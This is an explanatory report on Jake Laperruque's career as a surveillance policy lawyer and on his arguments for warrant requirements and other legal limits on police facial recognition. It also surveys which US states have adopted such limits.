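# Jake Laperruque's career and positions on government surveillance

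## Career, employers and places of publication

Jake Laperruque is an American lawyer and policy advocate who works on government surveillance. He works at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., where he is deputy director of the Security and Surveillance Project. Much of his public work argues that police and intelligence agencies should get a judge's approval before they use a powerful search tool on someone. He has applied this argument to facial recognition, software that identifies an unknown person by comparing an image of their face with many stored, named images, and to searches for Americans' communications in data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant.

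### Education and first years in Washington

Laperruque earned a B.S. from Washington University in St. Louis in 2010 and a J.D. from Harvard Law School in 2013, according to the author's note to Laperruque (2017), a law review article on surveillance from aircraft. His early jobs were in the Senate, as a policy fellow for Senator Robert Menendez and a law clerk for Senator Al Franken on the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Senate law clerks are usually law students or recent graduates who do legal research for the staff. The exact dates of these jobs are unclear, but both came before his first post at CDT.

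Laperruque held that post, fellow on privacy, surveillance and security, from 2013 to 2015. His subjects included surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), cybersecurity, encryption, location privacy and police body cameras, according to New America's *Jake Laperruque*, a biography from his next job. He started the year newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

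In a short piece from October 2014, *Whatever Happened to NSA Reform?*, Laperruque (2014) urged the Senate to vote on the USA FREEDOM Act before the session ended that December. The bill would have ended bulk collection, required more openness about surveillance, and added a special advocate for privacy and civil liberties to the secret FISA Court. Much of the piece is about political support for the bill. Eighty Democrats and 72 Republicans had co-sponsored the House version, and the Senate version had the backing of Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, as well as groups as far apart as the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association. When CDT testified on the bill to the Senate Intelligence Committee that June (CDT, 2014), its witness was a more senior colleague, a deputy director, which is the rank Laperruque holds now.

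In the 2014 piece, Laperruque also disagreed with some fellow reformers, who preferred to wait for Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to justify bulk collection, to expire in June 2015. He argued that the government could restart bulk collection under other statutes, and that expiry would bring no special advocate, no release of the court's important opinions and no better reporting.

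He was only partly right. The Senate blocked the bill that November, and Section 215 lapsed on June 1, 2015, as he had warned it might. But Congress passed a version of the USA FREEDOM Act the next day, so the deadline he distrusted probably helped reform. He later wrote about deadlines rather differently. In *Unpacking the President's Intelligence Advisory Board FISA 702 Report*, Laperruque (2023) ended by suggesting that the Biden administration might have to either accept court approval for searches for Americans' communications or let Section 702 expire.

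His early subjects included body cameras. Reformers wanted them as a check on the police, but they also film everyone an officer passes, and somebody has to decide who may search the footage. He also continued to work on location privacy. The 2017 law review article opens with an imagined city where a plane and a set of drones film everyone from above. Police zoom in on a protest, doctors' offices and a mosque and identify people by their faces, while federal agents go back through six months of footage to map the movements of hundreds of people. The scene combines location tracking with face identification, two years before his employer's main report on facial recognition.

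### The Constitution Project and POGO

After CDT, Laperruque became a fellow at the Open Technology Institute, the technology policy arm of the think tank New America. By 2016 he had moved to the Constitution Project. *Jake Laperruque*, a page in the video library of the public affairs broadcaster C-SPAN, lists him at a forum for the group that year. By March 2017 he was its senior counsel.

Virginia Sloan had founded the Constitution Project about twenty years earlier, in response to growing partisan division over constitutional rights. It put people of different politics on a committee and had them agree on recommendations. According to the group's own account, in LegiStorm's *Constitution Project*, the members came from government, universities, business and the law, and the group also filed amicus briefs, arguments that outsiders submit in someone else's court case.

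POGO's *Facing the Future of Surveillance* (2019) is a task force report on facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Constitutional rights group recommends laws limiting facial biometrics use* identified Laperruque as the report's principal author, but committee reports of this kind are negotiated, so it may not reflect his own view in every line.

In 2017 the Constitution Project became part of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has investigated waste, corruption and abuse of power in the federal government since 1981. POGO had until then dealt with Congress and the executive branch, and its director, Danielle Brian, said in POGO's *The Constitution Project Officially Becomes Part of the Project On Government Oversight* that the merger would add the judiciary. Laperruque stayed on, mostly as senior counsel, and oversaw work on privacy, surveillance and cybersecurity.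 He also took up election security there.

He was back at CDT, now as deputy director, by December 1, 2022, when he spoke to fellows at the National Press Foundation. He probably returned after April 2021, because his Just Security author page, *Jake Laperruque*, has shown his POGO title above an article from that month. The project's director is Greg Nojeim, whom Stand Together's *Greg Nojeim* describes as an expert on the Patriot Act, FISA and the Fourth Amendment. Laperruque was still speaking for CDT in March 2026.

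### Who pays, and what an advocacy lawyer does

CDT calls itself a nonpartisan technology policy advocacy organization, and foundations and technology companies fund it. The companies often share CDT's goals on surveillance. In his 2014 piece, Laperruque listed the largest of them among the USA FREEDOM Act's supporters and warned that without reform, American industry might keep losing business abroad. In his 2023 article, he made a similar point about data transfers between Europe and the United States. This commercial interest is worth knowing about, though it does not make the civil liberties arguments wrong. The companies' interests and CDT's sometimes conflict, since limits on police facial recognition would reduce some technology firms' sales.

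POGO's backers include the Hewlett Foundation, a large private foundation. The foundation's *Project on Government Oversight* describes the group as a long-standing recipient of general operating support, meaning money the group can spend as it sees fit. POGO also asks visitors to its website for donations.

Laperruque has worked as an advocacy counsel at both organizations. An advocacy counsel uses legal training to advance an organization's existing position by analyzing bills, proposing wording, writing for the press and testifying. The job differs from that of a litigator, who represents a client in a case that a judge decides, and from that of a law professor, who can change position without asking anyone. Any visible success takes the form of a statute or agency rule that many other people have also helped shape.

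Laperruque's writing is therefore argument, and we can fairly judge it by how he handles evidence for the other side. He does this reasonably well in the 2023 article, where he works through three cases that the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had offered in defense of warrantless searches. The third concerned a former US security clearance holder who was working with a Chinese intelligence officer. Laperruque admits that records of contact alone would not have shown whether this person was a foreign asset.

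### Where the work appears

Just Security, an online forum on national security law, published at least four of his articles from August 2016 to April 2021, including two on Section 702 and one on body cameras. Lawfare, a similar site with a larger share of authors from inside government, ran the 2023 article on the advisory board, but nothing suggests that he writes there regularly. Tech Policy Press, The Daily Beast and Common Dreams, a progressive news and opinion site, also have author pages under his name. The law review article is the closest he has come to academic publishing.

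He is a minor figure on television. C-SPAN's library holds six videos of him, which averaged 628 views per program in 2024, their best year. He appeared in them three times with Julian Sanchez and twice with Patrick Eddington, both then at the libertarian Cato Institute, and three times with Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the left-leaning Brennan Center for Justice. He has also taken part in events or publications of the conservative and libertarian Federalist Society, according to the society's *Jake Laperruque*, which notes that this implies no endorsement. This mix of groups fits the coalition he described in 2014.

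### Testimony

Laperruque testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security on May 22, 2024. His prepared statement, *Testimony of Jake Laperruque* (Laperruque, 2024), dealt with the use of AI in national security. He was the only witness from an advocacy group. The printed record, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025), shows that he was sworn in with three witnesses from industry: Troy Demmer of Gecko Robotics, which builds climbing robots that inspect infrastructure; Michael Sikorski of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks; and Ajay Amlani of iProov, which sells biometric identity checks.

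Representative Sheila Jackson Lee's prepared statement lists Laperruque as the "Democratic Witness." The label reflects how House committees choose witnesses. The majority, then Republican, picks most of them, and the minority usually gets one. The label indicates that Democrats expected his testimony to be useful, but it does not make him a party spokesman. Chairman Mark Green, a Republican, sent written questions to all four witnesses afterward.

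In *Facial Recognition Technology*, Laperruque testified to the Technology Working Group of the Presidential Commission on Law Enforcement and the Administration of Justice, which was part of the executive branch, not Congress. Attorney General William Barr had convened the commission, and its members were federal law enforcement officials, police chiefs and sheriffs, according to EFF (2020), the testimony of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also spoke there. That made the commission a less receptive audience than most for someone seeking limits on police technology.

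Other submissions were made only in writing. In *Testimony in Support of Massachusetts Legislation to Regulate Face Surveillance*, Laperruque wrote to a joint committee of the state legislature in favor of two bills, explicitly on behalf of the Constitution Project at POGO. This report treats two other documents as statements of the organization's positions: POGO (2021), a letter to a Massachusetts commission on facial recognition, and POGO's *Testimony In Support of Limits on Funding for Face Recognition Surveillance*, which asked a congressional subcommittee to restrict Justice Department funding for the technology. The positions match his own, but that is weak evidence that he wrote the documents.

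### Warrants, probable cause and face matching

A warrant is a judge's written permission for a search, which officials must get beforehand. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a judge may issue one only if the facts in the request establish probable cause. This standard is much lower than proof. In an ordinary criminal case, it requires a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Under surveillance statutes, the requirement varies. Laperruque explains that the main type of FISA warrant requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, while a Wiretap Act warrant requires probable cause that the search will return evidence of a specified crime. To get records of who contacted whom, without the content, the government often has to show only that the records are relevant to an investigation.

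In a March 2026 interview with National Public Radio, Laperruque used an analogy to explain what is lost when federal agencies buy phone location data from commercial brokers without going to a judge. As Resch retells it in *Surveillance for Sale*, police who have no warrant pay a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key and walk in through the front door. The analogy is forceful partly because it involves a home, where Fourth Amendment protection is strongest, and defenders of the purchases would deny that data on open sale deserves the same protection.

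Facial recognition uses most of the same technology as face verification, which checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. In both, software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, measures how close that list is to another, and reports a match if they are close enough. Face verification makes one comparison, against the person someone claims to be, while facial recognition compares the face with every face in a database and often returns several candidates, ranked by similarity.

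The risk of a false match grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. A stranger who picks up a locked phone then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it, but a search through a million photographs of other people will produce about ten false matches. The phone's owner also chose to set up the check, whereas a person whose photograph is in a police database may never learn that a search took place.

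## Why he wants facial recognition limited by warrants

Laperruque made his fullest case for a warrant requirement in the March 2019 task force report *Facing the Future of Surveillance*, of which he was principal author, and in his 2020 testimony to the presidential commission on law enforcement. The task force included a serving transit police chief, a retired Baltimore police major and two researchers from Georgetown Law's privacy center. It accepted that facial recognition helps police solve crimes, but argued for limits on four grounds: people keep some privacy in public, scale changes what identification means, the tool can expose people who need anonymity, and mistakes hurt innocent people. The first three grounds support a warrant requirement fairly well, while the fourth mostly supports other rules.

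### Privacy in public

Laperruque relies on *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision, to argue that cameras can invade people's privacy even on a public street, where any police officer may look at their faces. Investigators in that case had obtained phone company records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. They had a court order, but the statute required only "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than probable cause. The Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements, including those in public, and that police generally need a warrant for such records.

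POGO's task force concluded that the Fourth Amendment limits how much the government may learn about people wherever they are. It thought the case for limits was even stronger for facial recognition than for phone tracking, because people can leave their phones at home but not their faces. Police also have to get phone records from a company, which can insist on a court order, but they run many cameras themselves. The task force expected police to use facial recognition to get around limits on phone tracking, noting that they had already moved on to tracking phones by the time the Supreme Court restricted GPS trackers on cars in 2012.

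One weakness in the analogy is that the *Carpenter* majority called its decision narrow and said it did not "call into question conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras", according to FindLaw's text of the opinion. Facial recognition often starts with a picture from such a camera. Identifying a person in one photograph also shows only where that person was at one moment, while *Carpenter* concerned at least seven days of movements.

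The difference in amount matters less after *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they got two hours of a man's phone location data from Google. Police had asked for data on every phone near a robbed credit union because, as in most facial recognition searches, they didn't know whom they were looking for. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that even short records let officers see who attended a gun show or a political rally, which is much the same point Laperruque had made about cameras.

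But people also carry their phones into private buildings, and Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the credit union was a public place. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the ruling may affect other searches for a suspect in a large database. The Court did not decide whether the ruling covers searches of face databases, so Laperruque's proposal still depends mainly on legislators.

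### Forty-eight million photographs

Laperruque disputed the argument that facial recognition needs no special rules because it only does what an officer with a very good memory could do. Texas police could search more than 24 million mugshots and 24 million driver's license photographs. The software does this almost instantly, while an officer with a perfect memory who spent one second on each photograph would need 48 million seconds, or over 555 days without a break.

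Laperruque's better argument is that facial recognition lets police search the records of people they have never arrested. Speed alone doesn't make a search intrusive, since police also search large fingerprint files by computer. But police typically hold fingerprints and DNA profiles only for people they have arrested, he wrote, while many agencies can search the photographs of everyone with a driver's license. They can also photograph someone from a distance without the person's knowledge. The task force estimated that police could search photographs of about half of American adults, and it counted more than 52,000 FBI searches in fiscal year 2018.

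This is a good argument for having some rule, but not necessarily one that involves a judge, since a department could instead require a supervisor's approval and log every search. The case for a judge depends more on what police might do with the tool if they supervised themselves.

### Protesters, worshippers and sources

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the civil rights group to hand over its membership list, because exposure could frighten people away. The task force pointed out that police could now make a similar list by putting a facial recognition camera outside a meeting. They could do the same at a mosque, a union hall or an addiction clinic. The software could save an unidentified face as "Addiction Clinic Attendee #371", and officers could attach a name years later. Journalists' sources would also be at risk. Some already leave their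 phones at home when they meet a reporter, but a camera could still identify them on the way.

The main American example is from Baltimore. Geofeedia, a company that monitored social media for police, said officers there had run photographs from protests through facial recognition, found people with outstanding warrants and arrested them "directly from the crowd". Laperruque told the commission that the effort appeared aimed at disrupting and punishing protest.

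The evidence for this is thin. The account comes from a vendor that had an interest in making its product look effective, and the motive is Laperruque's inference. The danger is still real, because an arrest on a valid warrant is lawful and some cities have many outstanding warrants for petty offenses. Police who can name everyone in a crowd can choose whom to arrest, and they may choose people because of what they are protesting.

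### Mistakes, and the reply that a match is only a lead

Facial recognition works best when both pictures are good. The stored image is usually a sharp, front-facing photograph, but the picture police want to identify may come from a distant camera in bad light. Some departments' practices make matches even less reliable. Laperruque described one department whose system always returned five candidates, however poor the resemblance. He said others had searched with police sketches, with faces that officers had partly filled in by computer, or with a photograph of a celebrity who looked like the suspect.

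Errors are also more common for some racial groups than for others. Laperruque cited tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, in which some systems made false matches 100 times as often for people of African or East Asian descent as for white people. These tests are better evidence than the 2019 report had, because the task force relied on an MIT study of software that classifies faces by sex, a technique it defined as separate from facial recognition.

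Police often reply that a match is only a lead for detectives to check. T.K. Waters, the sheriff in Jacksonville, Florida, said in 2025 that a match alone is not probable cause for an arrest, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). Laperruque's answer to this argument was that nobody would accept contaminated DNA samples in an investigation because they were "just used for leads". A bad lead can shape the rest of an investigation. In a New York case he cited, officers texted a witness the photograph of a single possible match and asked, "Is this the guy…?" Proper procedure was to have the witness pick the suspect out of an array of photographs.

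The DNA comparison is a little unfair, since detectives follow up unreliable tips all the time and a good photograph can produce a good match. But he was right that police can come to treat a tentative lead as firm evidence. In a Florida lawsuit, a Fort Myers man named Dillon says police wrongly arrested him over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of the state. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the officer who applied for the warrant left out of the application the poor quality of the image and license plate data suggesting that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county. No court has yet tested these allegations.

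If they are true, they also show that a warrant can't be relied on to catch a false match. A magistrate approved the arrest, apparently without the facts that would have cast doubt on the match. Laperruque's proposal would add a judge's review before police run the search, when there is no match to question. If the picture showed someone committing a listed crime, the judge would probably approve the search, and the software could still return the wrong man. Protection against errors has to come from rules about image quality, independent checks and disclosure.

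### The British trials and newer results

Real-time facial recognition software checks every face in a live video feed against a list of wanted people. Laperruque told the commission that in British pilot programs, its error rate was 91% for South Wales police and 98% for London's Metropolitan Police. These rates are the share of alerts that were wrong, so South Wales police received about ten false alerts for each true one, and the Metropolitan Police received 49.

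Laperruque's error rates measure the share of alerts that are wrong, not the share of all scanned faces that are wrongly flagged. If 100,000 people walk past a camera and the system produces 100 alerts, 91 of them wrong, the error rate is 91% by his measure, even though the software has wrongly flagged fewer than one passerby in a thousand. The 91% figure matters more to an officer deciding whether to stop someone, while an innocent passerby has more reason to care about the lower rate.

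The figures came from early pilots, and POGO itself called them "early results" when it asked a House subcommittee to restrict funding. London's numbers are now very different. In the year to September 2025, police cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 10 false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force often quotes this as a rate of 0.0003%, which isn't directly comparable with the old 98% because it is a share of faces scanned, not of alerts. The force also credited the scanning with 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a true alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false.

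The cameras wrongly flagged ten people. Officers arrested none of them as a result, and didn't stop four of them. Eight of the ten were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Their announcement doesn't include the number of wanted people the cameras missed. A force can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but the cameras will then miss more wanted people.

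A low error rate doesn't guarantee that scanning is useful, either. A trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

Laperruque had asked the commission to prohibit real-time scanning "while this form of facial recognition is so prone to error". Because he tied the prohibition to error, London's results greatly weaken his case for it. The task force had predicted that accuracy problems would last because police would move on to harder uses as the software improved. That may still prove right in other settings. His privacy argument still holds, since a more accurate camera network is also better at tracking people.

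### The nine recommendations

The task force made nine recommendations, written mainly for Congress and state legislatures:

1. Before identifying someone, police would need a judge's approval, based on probable cause that the person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime. There are exceptions for emergencies, victims, missing persons and identity checks at booking. An officer who has already stopped someone would need probable cause but no judge. As with wiretaps, police would have to exhaust ordinary methods first, and courts would exclude evidence from searches that broke the rules.
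2. The same approval would apply when police use a face to record someone's locations, activities or contacts without a name.
3. Police could use real-time facial recognition only in emergencies. A state's attorney general, or the US Attorney General, would have to authorize it in writing, and officials would have to justify it to a court within 24 hours of starting. Scanning would stop when the emergency ended or after 72 hours, unless the court allowed another 72.
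4. A serious-crime limit would cover everything except identification after an arrest. The list has homicide, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, arson, kidnapping, child exploitation, first-degree burglary and thefts of at least $1,000.
5. In an investigation, officers would give a match the same weight as information from a confidential informant. For an immediate stop or arrest, they would treat it like an anonymous 911 call. Separate officers would run the searches.
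6. Body cameras would have no real-time facial recognition, indefinitely.
7. An independent body such as NIST would test each system in field conditions and across demographic groups.
8. Under a notice requirement, prosecutors would tell defendants before trial about any use of facial recognition, even if it had only led to other evidence. They would also disclose the vendor, the confidence threshold and how the system presented its results.
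9. Agencies could share data and tools only with agencies that follow equally strong rules.

Comparing a match to an informant's tip is a clever response to the claim that a match is only a lead, because judges already know how to weigh tips and usually expect police to corroborate an anonymous one before acting on it. The task force worried that if any match could justify a stop, departments would have a reason to buy software that produced more matches, accurate or not.

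The notice requirement may protect against errors even more, because a defense lawyer can't challenge a search without knowing about it. According to the task force, police in Pinellas County, Florida, used facial recognition for 15 years without telling the public defender. Disclosure won't always change the result, however. In an Ohio case, a trial judge threw out evidence because a detective's affidavit omitted key details about a match. *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant* reports that an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025, finding enough other evidence for probable cause.

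The serious-crime limit is looser than it sounds, since stealing an expensive laptop would count as a serious crime. The limit would still have ruled out scanning a protest for people with unpaid traffic tickets.

Laperruque's 2020 list had 12 items and was stricter in places. He asked for bans on real-time scanning and on searches with sketches or lookalikes, public debate before a department adopts the technology, and regular audits with public results.

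### What a warrant would cost the police

Laperruque argued that a warrant requirement would hinder police little. Most investigations that use facial recognition start with a picture of someone committing a crime, and that picture supplies probable cause. Officers don't need a name to get the warrant, because they are asking to identify the person in the image. POGO's *Facial Recognition Surveillance Faces New Calls for Legal Limits* illustrates the distinction he had in mind: a judge might let police identify a suspect caught on a security camera, but not build a database of people at a political event.

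A warrant requirement works well for clear cases. If a camera films a man firing a gun, the application might take an hour or two, and the judge would almost certainly grant it. The case is harder if the camera films a man walking out of a building ten minutes after a burglary, since he may be the burglar or a tenant. Police would need more evidence to get a warrant to identify him, but they may have to identify him to get that evidence.

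The 2019 version would also hinder police more than his testimony implies, because they would have to exhaust ordinary methods first. Wiretap law has this rule because listening to someone's calls is a last resort. Facial recognition is often an easy first step, and it would lose much of its value if detectives had to interview neighbors and follow up other leads before using it. Laperruque didn't repeat this condition when he told the commission that a warrant "should not be a significant barrier to legitimate use", a claim that is much easier to believe without it.

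The hardest case for Laperruque's position is identifying witnesses. Suppose a camera shows a woman a few feet from a murder, looking straight at the killer, and police want to identify her so they can ask what she saw. They have no probable cause to believe she committed a crime, and the task force's exceptions cover victims and missing persons but not witnesses. Unless there is an emergency, police would have to find her some other way, perhaps by publishing her picture, which could be worse for her privacy and safety.

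The problem comes from the wording. An ordinary search warrant depends on how likely police are to find evidence, so they can search someone who isn't a suspect. The task force, however, required police to suspect the person in the picture. In *Chatrie*, police told the magistrate that phone data might help them find witnesses as well as the robber, and the Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether that warrant was valid.

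A broad exception for witnesses would let police identify a whole crowd at a march if someone broke a window, because everyone nearby is a possible witness. A narrower exception could work. For example, a judge might let police search for one person whom the footage shows in a position to see a listed crime, and bar them from using the result for anything else. Neither the 2019 report nor the 2020 testimony includes such a rule.

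### Regulation or a ban

Many campaigners think such rules are too weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which testified to the same commission, supports banning government use of face surveillance. Supporters of a ban argue that judges seldom refuse warrants, that a later legislature can loosen any rule, and that the cameras and databases will still be there when it does. A ban is also easier to enforce, because nobody has to check whether each search was proper.

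Laperruque chose regulation, but his recommendations to the commission apply "if" police use facial recognition, which leaves a community free to refuse it. The task force likewise said that federal law should not stop states or cities from banning the technology. Because the task force included police officers, it was never likely to call for a national ban, so its report doesn't show whether he would have preferred one.

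The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with industry support, opposes both bans and moratoriums. Its objection applies to the task force's freeze on facial recognition in body cameras and to Laperruque's call to prohibit real-time scanning. London's recent results support ITIF's position, because a ban based on the early pilots would have stayed in force after the error rates that justified it had fallen. The results do less to weaken the case for a warrant requirement, which doesn't depend on the software being inaccurate.

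Some legal scholars hold a similar middle position. Ferguson (2021), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, proposed banning generalized face surveillance and requiring a probable-cause warrant to identify someone. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, also argued for facial recognition warrants. Several states have since adopted parts of this approach, though usually with weaker rules than Laperruque wanted.

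## Which of these limits have become law

Congress has adopted none of the recommendations of Laperruque's task force, and no state has adopted all of them. Still, fifteen states had some limits on police use of facial recognition by the end of 2024, according to Laperruque's survey for Tech Policy Press, *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025). Oregon passed the first such law in 2017, and it covered only body cameras.

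### Fifteen states

The survey counted these rules:

| Rule | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant, probable cause or court order | 4 | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| Serious-crime limit | 6 | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
| Notice requirement | 5 | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
| Testing and accuracy standards | 2 | Colorado, Virginia |
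| No arrest on a match alone | 7 | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |

The other three of the fifteen states are Oregon, New Hampshire and Minnesota. The survey's chart lists them only for rules on body cameras, though its map puts Minnesota in a stronger group. Montana has four of the five kinds of rule in the table, more than any other state.

Laperruque expected more states to adopt limits, but the count seems to have stalled. Reason Foundation's 2026 commentary *Our privacy laws need upgrades* still gives 15. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, counts 13 states and 23 localities in its *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). That guide covers only laws that specifically address facial recognition, so it may leave out New Jersey, where the rule comes from a court. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition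 law, states rush to fill void* (2025) gives a larger figure of 23 states, but it refers to laws on what companies do with biometric data.

Several bills failed or stalled in 2026. New Hampshire's House rejected a warrant requirement, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1283 (2026)* (2026), and a Colorado Senate committee postponed another in February, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Surveillance Technology by Law Enforcement* (2026). Illinois lawmakers sent a proposed police ban back to the Rules Committee. A Hawaii bill that also failed would have let police search with either a warrant or reasonable suspicion that the person had committed a crime, according to the text in Civil Beat's *SB 2049* (2026). Police would seldom have needed a warrant, since reasonable suspicion is easier to show than probable cause.

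A Texas law on biometric data took effect in January 2026. According to the Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025), it bars government bodies from collecting biometric data without consent where doing so infringes someone's rights or breaks another state law, but does not otherwise restrict biometrics. It is hard to count this law among the limits Laperruque wanted.

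### Montana and Utah

Laperruque described Montana, in 2023, and Utah, in 2024, as the first states to require a warrant for police facial recognition. His claim holds for ordinary searches, which use a single still photograph. Insurance Journal's *Washington Governor Signs Facial Recognition Law Curbing Use* (2020) reported that Washington's law required a warrant except in emergencies, but that requirement covers ongoing surveillance, real-time identification and persistent tracking, and police there can run an ordinary search without a warrant.

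In Montana, police must show probable cause that the person they want to identify committed a serious crime, was the victim of one, or witnessed one. Laperruque objected to including witnesses because police could use a single assault at a large protest as a pretext to identify dozens of people nearby who might have seen it. He suggested removing witnesses from the law, or letting police search for them only when the investigation really needs it.

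The 2019 recommendations had no rule for witnesses, and he now accepted that police may have a legitimate reason to look for a witness. Removing the category would prevent them from doing so. His second suggestion is better, though it may not protect the protesters he had in mind. If nobody at a march will talk to detectives, the ordinary methods fail quickly, and police can then say that they need the software. A limit on how many people police may identify would help more.

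Utah already had a serious-crime limit when it added its warrant requirement. The law requires a warrant to "obtain biometric surveillance information", a phrase that covers any use of software to identify or locate someone by physical features. The law does not specify whether police can get a warrant to identify someone who isn't a suspect.

Laperruque objects mainly to Utah's exemptions. Police need no warrant at law enforcement buildings, critical infrastructure, courthouses, public schools and airports. Elsewhere, they can skip the warrant if they document a reasonable suspicion that a specific person is threatening to commit a violent felony. To find that person in a crowd with live cameras, the software has to check everybody's face. Laperruque thought reasonable suspicion was too low a standard for such a scan and wanted a judge to review it.

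He is right about Utah's standard. Reasonable suspicion is what an officer needs to stop one person briefly on the street, and Utah lets it justify scanning thousands of people. The list of exempt places is also a problem, because children must attend school and defendants must appear in court. Montana's law is better. It prohibits "continuous" facial recognition and requires human review and audits, according to National Law Review's *Montana Passes Law Regulating Facial Recognition Use by Police*.

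Maine and Massachusetts had each adopted about half of a warrant requirement before this. Maine's law, in force since October 2021, requires probable cause that the person in the picture committed a serious crime, but police don't have to take their evidence to a judge. Massachusetts does require a judge's order, except in emergencies, but the judge needs only reasonable grounds to believe the search will produce information relevant to an investigation. This standard is close to the one the Supreme Court found too weak for phone location records in *Carpenter*.

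In other ways Maine's law is still among the strongest. It prohibits most government use of facial recognition, including in public schools. People can sue over unlawful searches, and the state must delete the results and can't use them as evidence, according to The Verge Today's *Maine facial recognition ban state law*.

Laperruque had argued for rules like these for years, including in Massachusetts, but that doesn't make him responsible for any of the laws. The ACLU of Maine credits Maine's law to negotiations among the bill's sponsor, ACLU staff, the state police and the Department of Public Safety.

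### Maryland, New Jersey and the right to know

Maryland's 2024 law limits facial recognition searches to a list of serious crimes and makes prosecutors tell defendants when the technology contributed to the charges against them. Laperruque called both rules essential. The law does not require a warrant. The state's police chiefs' and sheriffs' associations supported the legislation, according to Conduit Street's *New Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), and the legislature passed it unanimously, as Biometric Update's *Maryland bill on police use of facial recognition* reported. Police can apparently accept both rules, but it is unclear whether they would also have backed a warrant requirement.

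New Jersey's notice requirement comes from a court ruling, *New Jersey v. Arteaga* (2023). The appellate court held that defendants must be told about police use of facial recognition, because due process entitles them to information that might help their defense. The principle comes from *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 Supreme Court decision requiring prosecutors to hand over evidence favorable to the accused.

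Laperruque explained that a defense lawyer could use the details to challenge the search. They might show that police used a blurry picture or altered it before running the search, or that the settings made a false match likely. The lawyer could also ask what police did about the other candidates.

A notice requirement helps only people whom prosecutors charge, so someone whom police identify at a protest but never arrest still isn't told. New Jersey's legislature has been slower than its courts. In November 2026 it was considering two bills on police technology, one of which would have the attorney general study the use of facial recognition and recommend a statewide policy (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

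### Why he prefers Detroit's rules

Seven states forbid police to arrest someone on the "sole basis" of a facial recognition match. Laperruque thinks this is too weak, because a match can still be nearly all the evidence. Suppose the software picks out a man who looks like the robber, and detectives put his photograph in a lineup. The witness chooses him. Police now have two pieces of evidence, which satisfies the rule, but the second depends on the first. The software chose him because he looked like the robber, and the witness may have chosen him for the same reason.

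Detroit has stricter rules because of Robert Williams, the first person known to have been wrongly arrested and jailed after a facial recognition error. Williams and the ACLU took legal action, and Detroit's police agreed to change their procedures in a 2024 settlement. Before putting someone in a lineup, police must have other evidence that supports the match. They must use a different photograph from the one the software returned, and they can't tell the witness about the match. Officers must be trained in the risks of facial recognition, and defendants get details of how police used the technology.

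These rules address how a bad lead contaminates an investigation. Laperruque had this worry about the New York officers who texted a witness a single photograph. The requirement for other evidence probably matters most, because a new photograph of the wrong man still shows the same face. The ACLU of Maryland made a similar argument to the state's police in 2024, saying that a match followed by a lineup isn't enough for probable cause.

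Laperruque wanted the states with sole-basis rules to adopt Detroit's approach. But the settlement covers only Detroit's police department, and as with most such rules, outsiders can check whether detectives followed it only if someone discloses the match.

### Live cameras and body cameras

In January 2025 Laperruque wrote that there were "no documented uses" of untargeted live scanning by American police. The public didn't yet know that officers in New Orleans had been receiving real-time alerts about wanted people from a private camera network since 2023, according to The Marshall Project (2025), which cites later reporting by the Washington Post.

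It isn't clear how far the practice has spread. The Reason Foundation says police in New York and Ohio also get live alerts, but the newsletter digitalforensicslas says American police typically use facial recognition after a crime, to search stills from cameras. New Orleans shows that real-time facial recognition is already in use in the United States, and that a privately run network can introduce it with little public notice.

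Limits on facial recognition in body cameras have been slower to become law. California banned it from January 2020, but only for three years. A 2022 bill would have made the ban permanent, according to Biometric Update's *The tide on face biometric bans is turning … and keeps turning*, but the ban expired in January 2023. Laperruque called this the one clear setback in his survey. The task force had wanted real-time recognition kept off body cameras indefinitely, and California's experience is a good argument for a ban without an expiry date.

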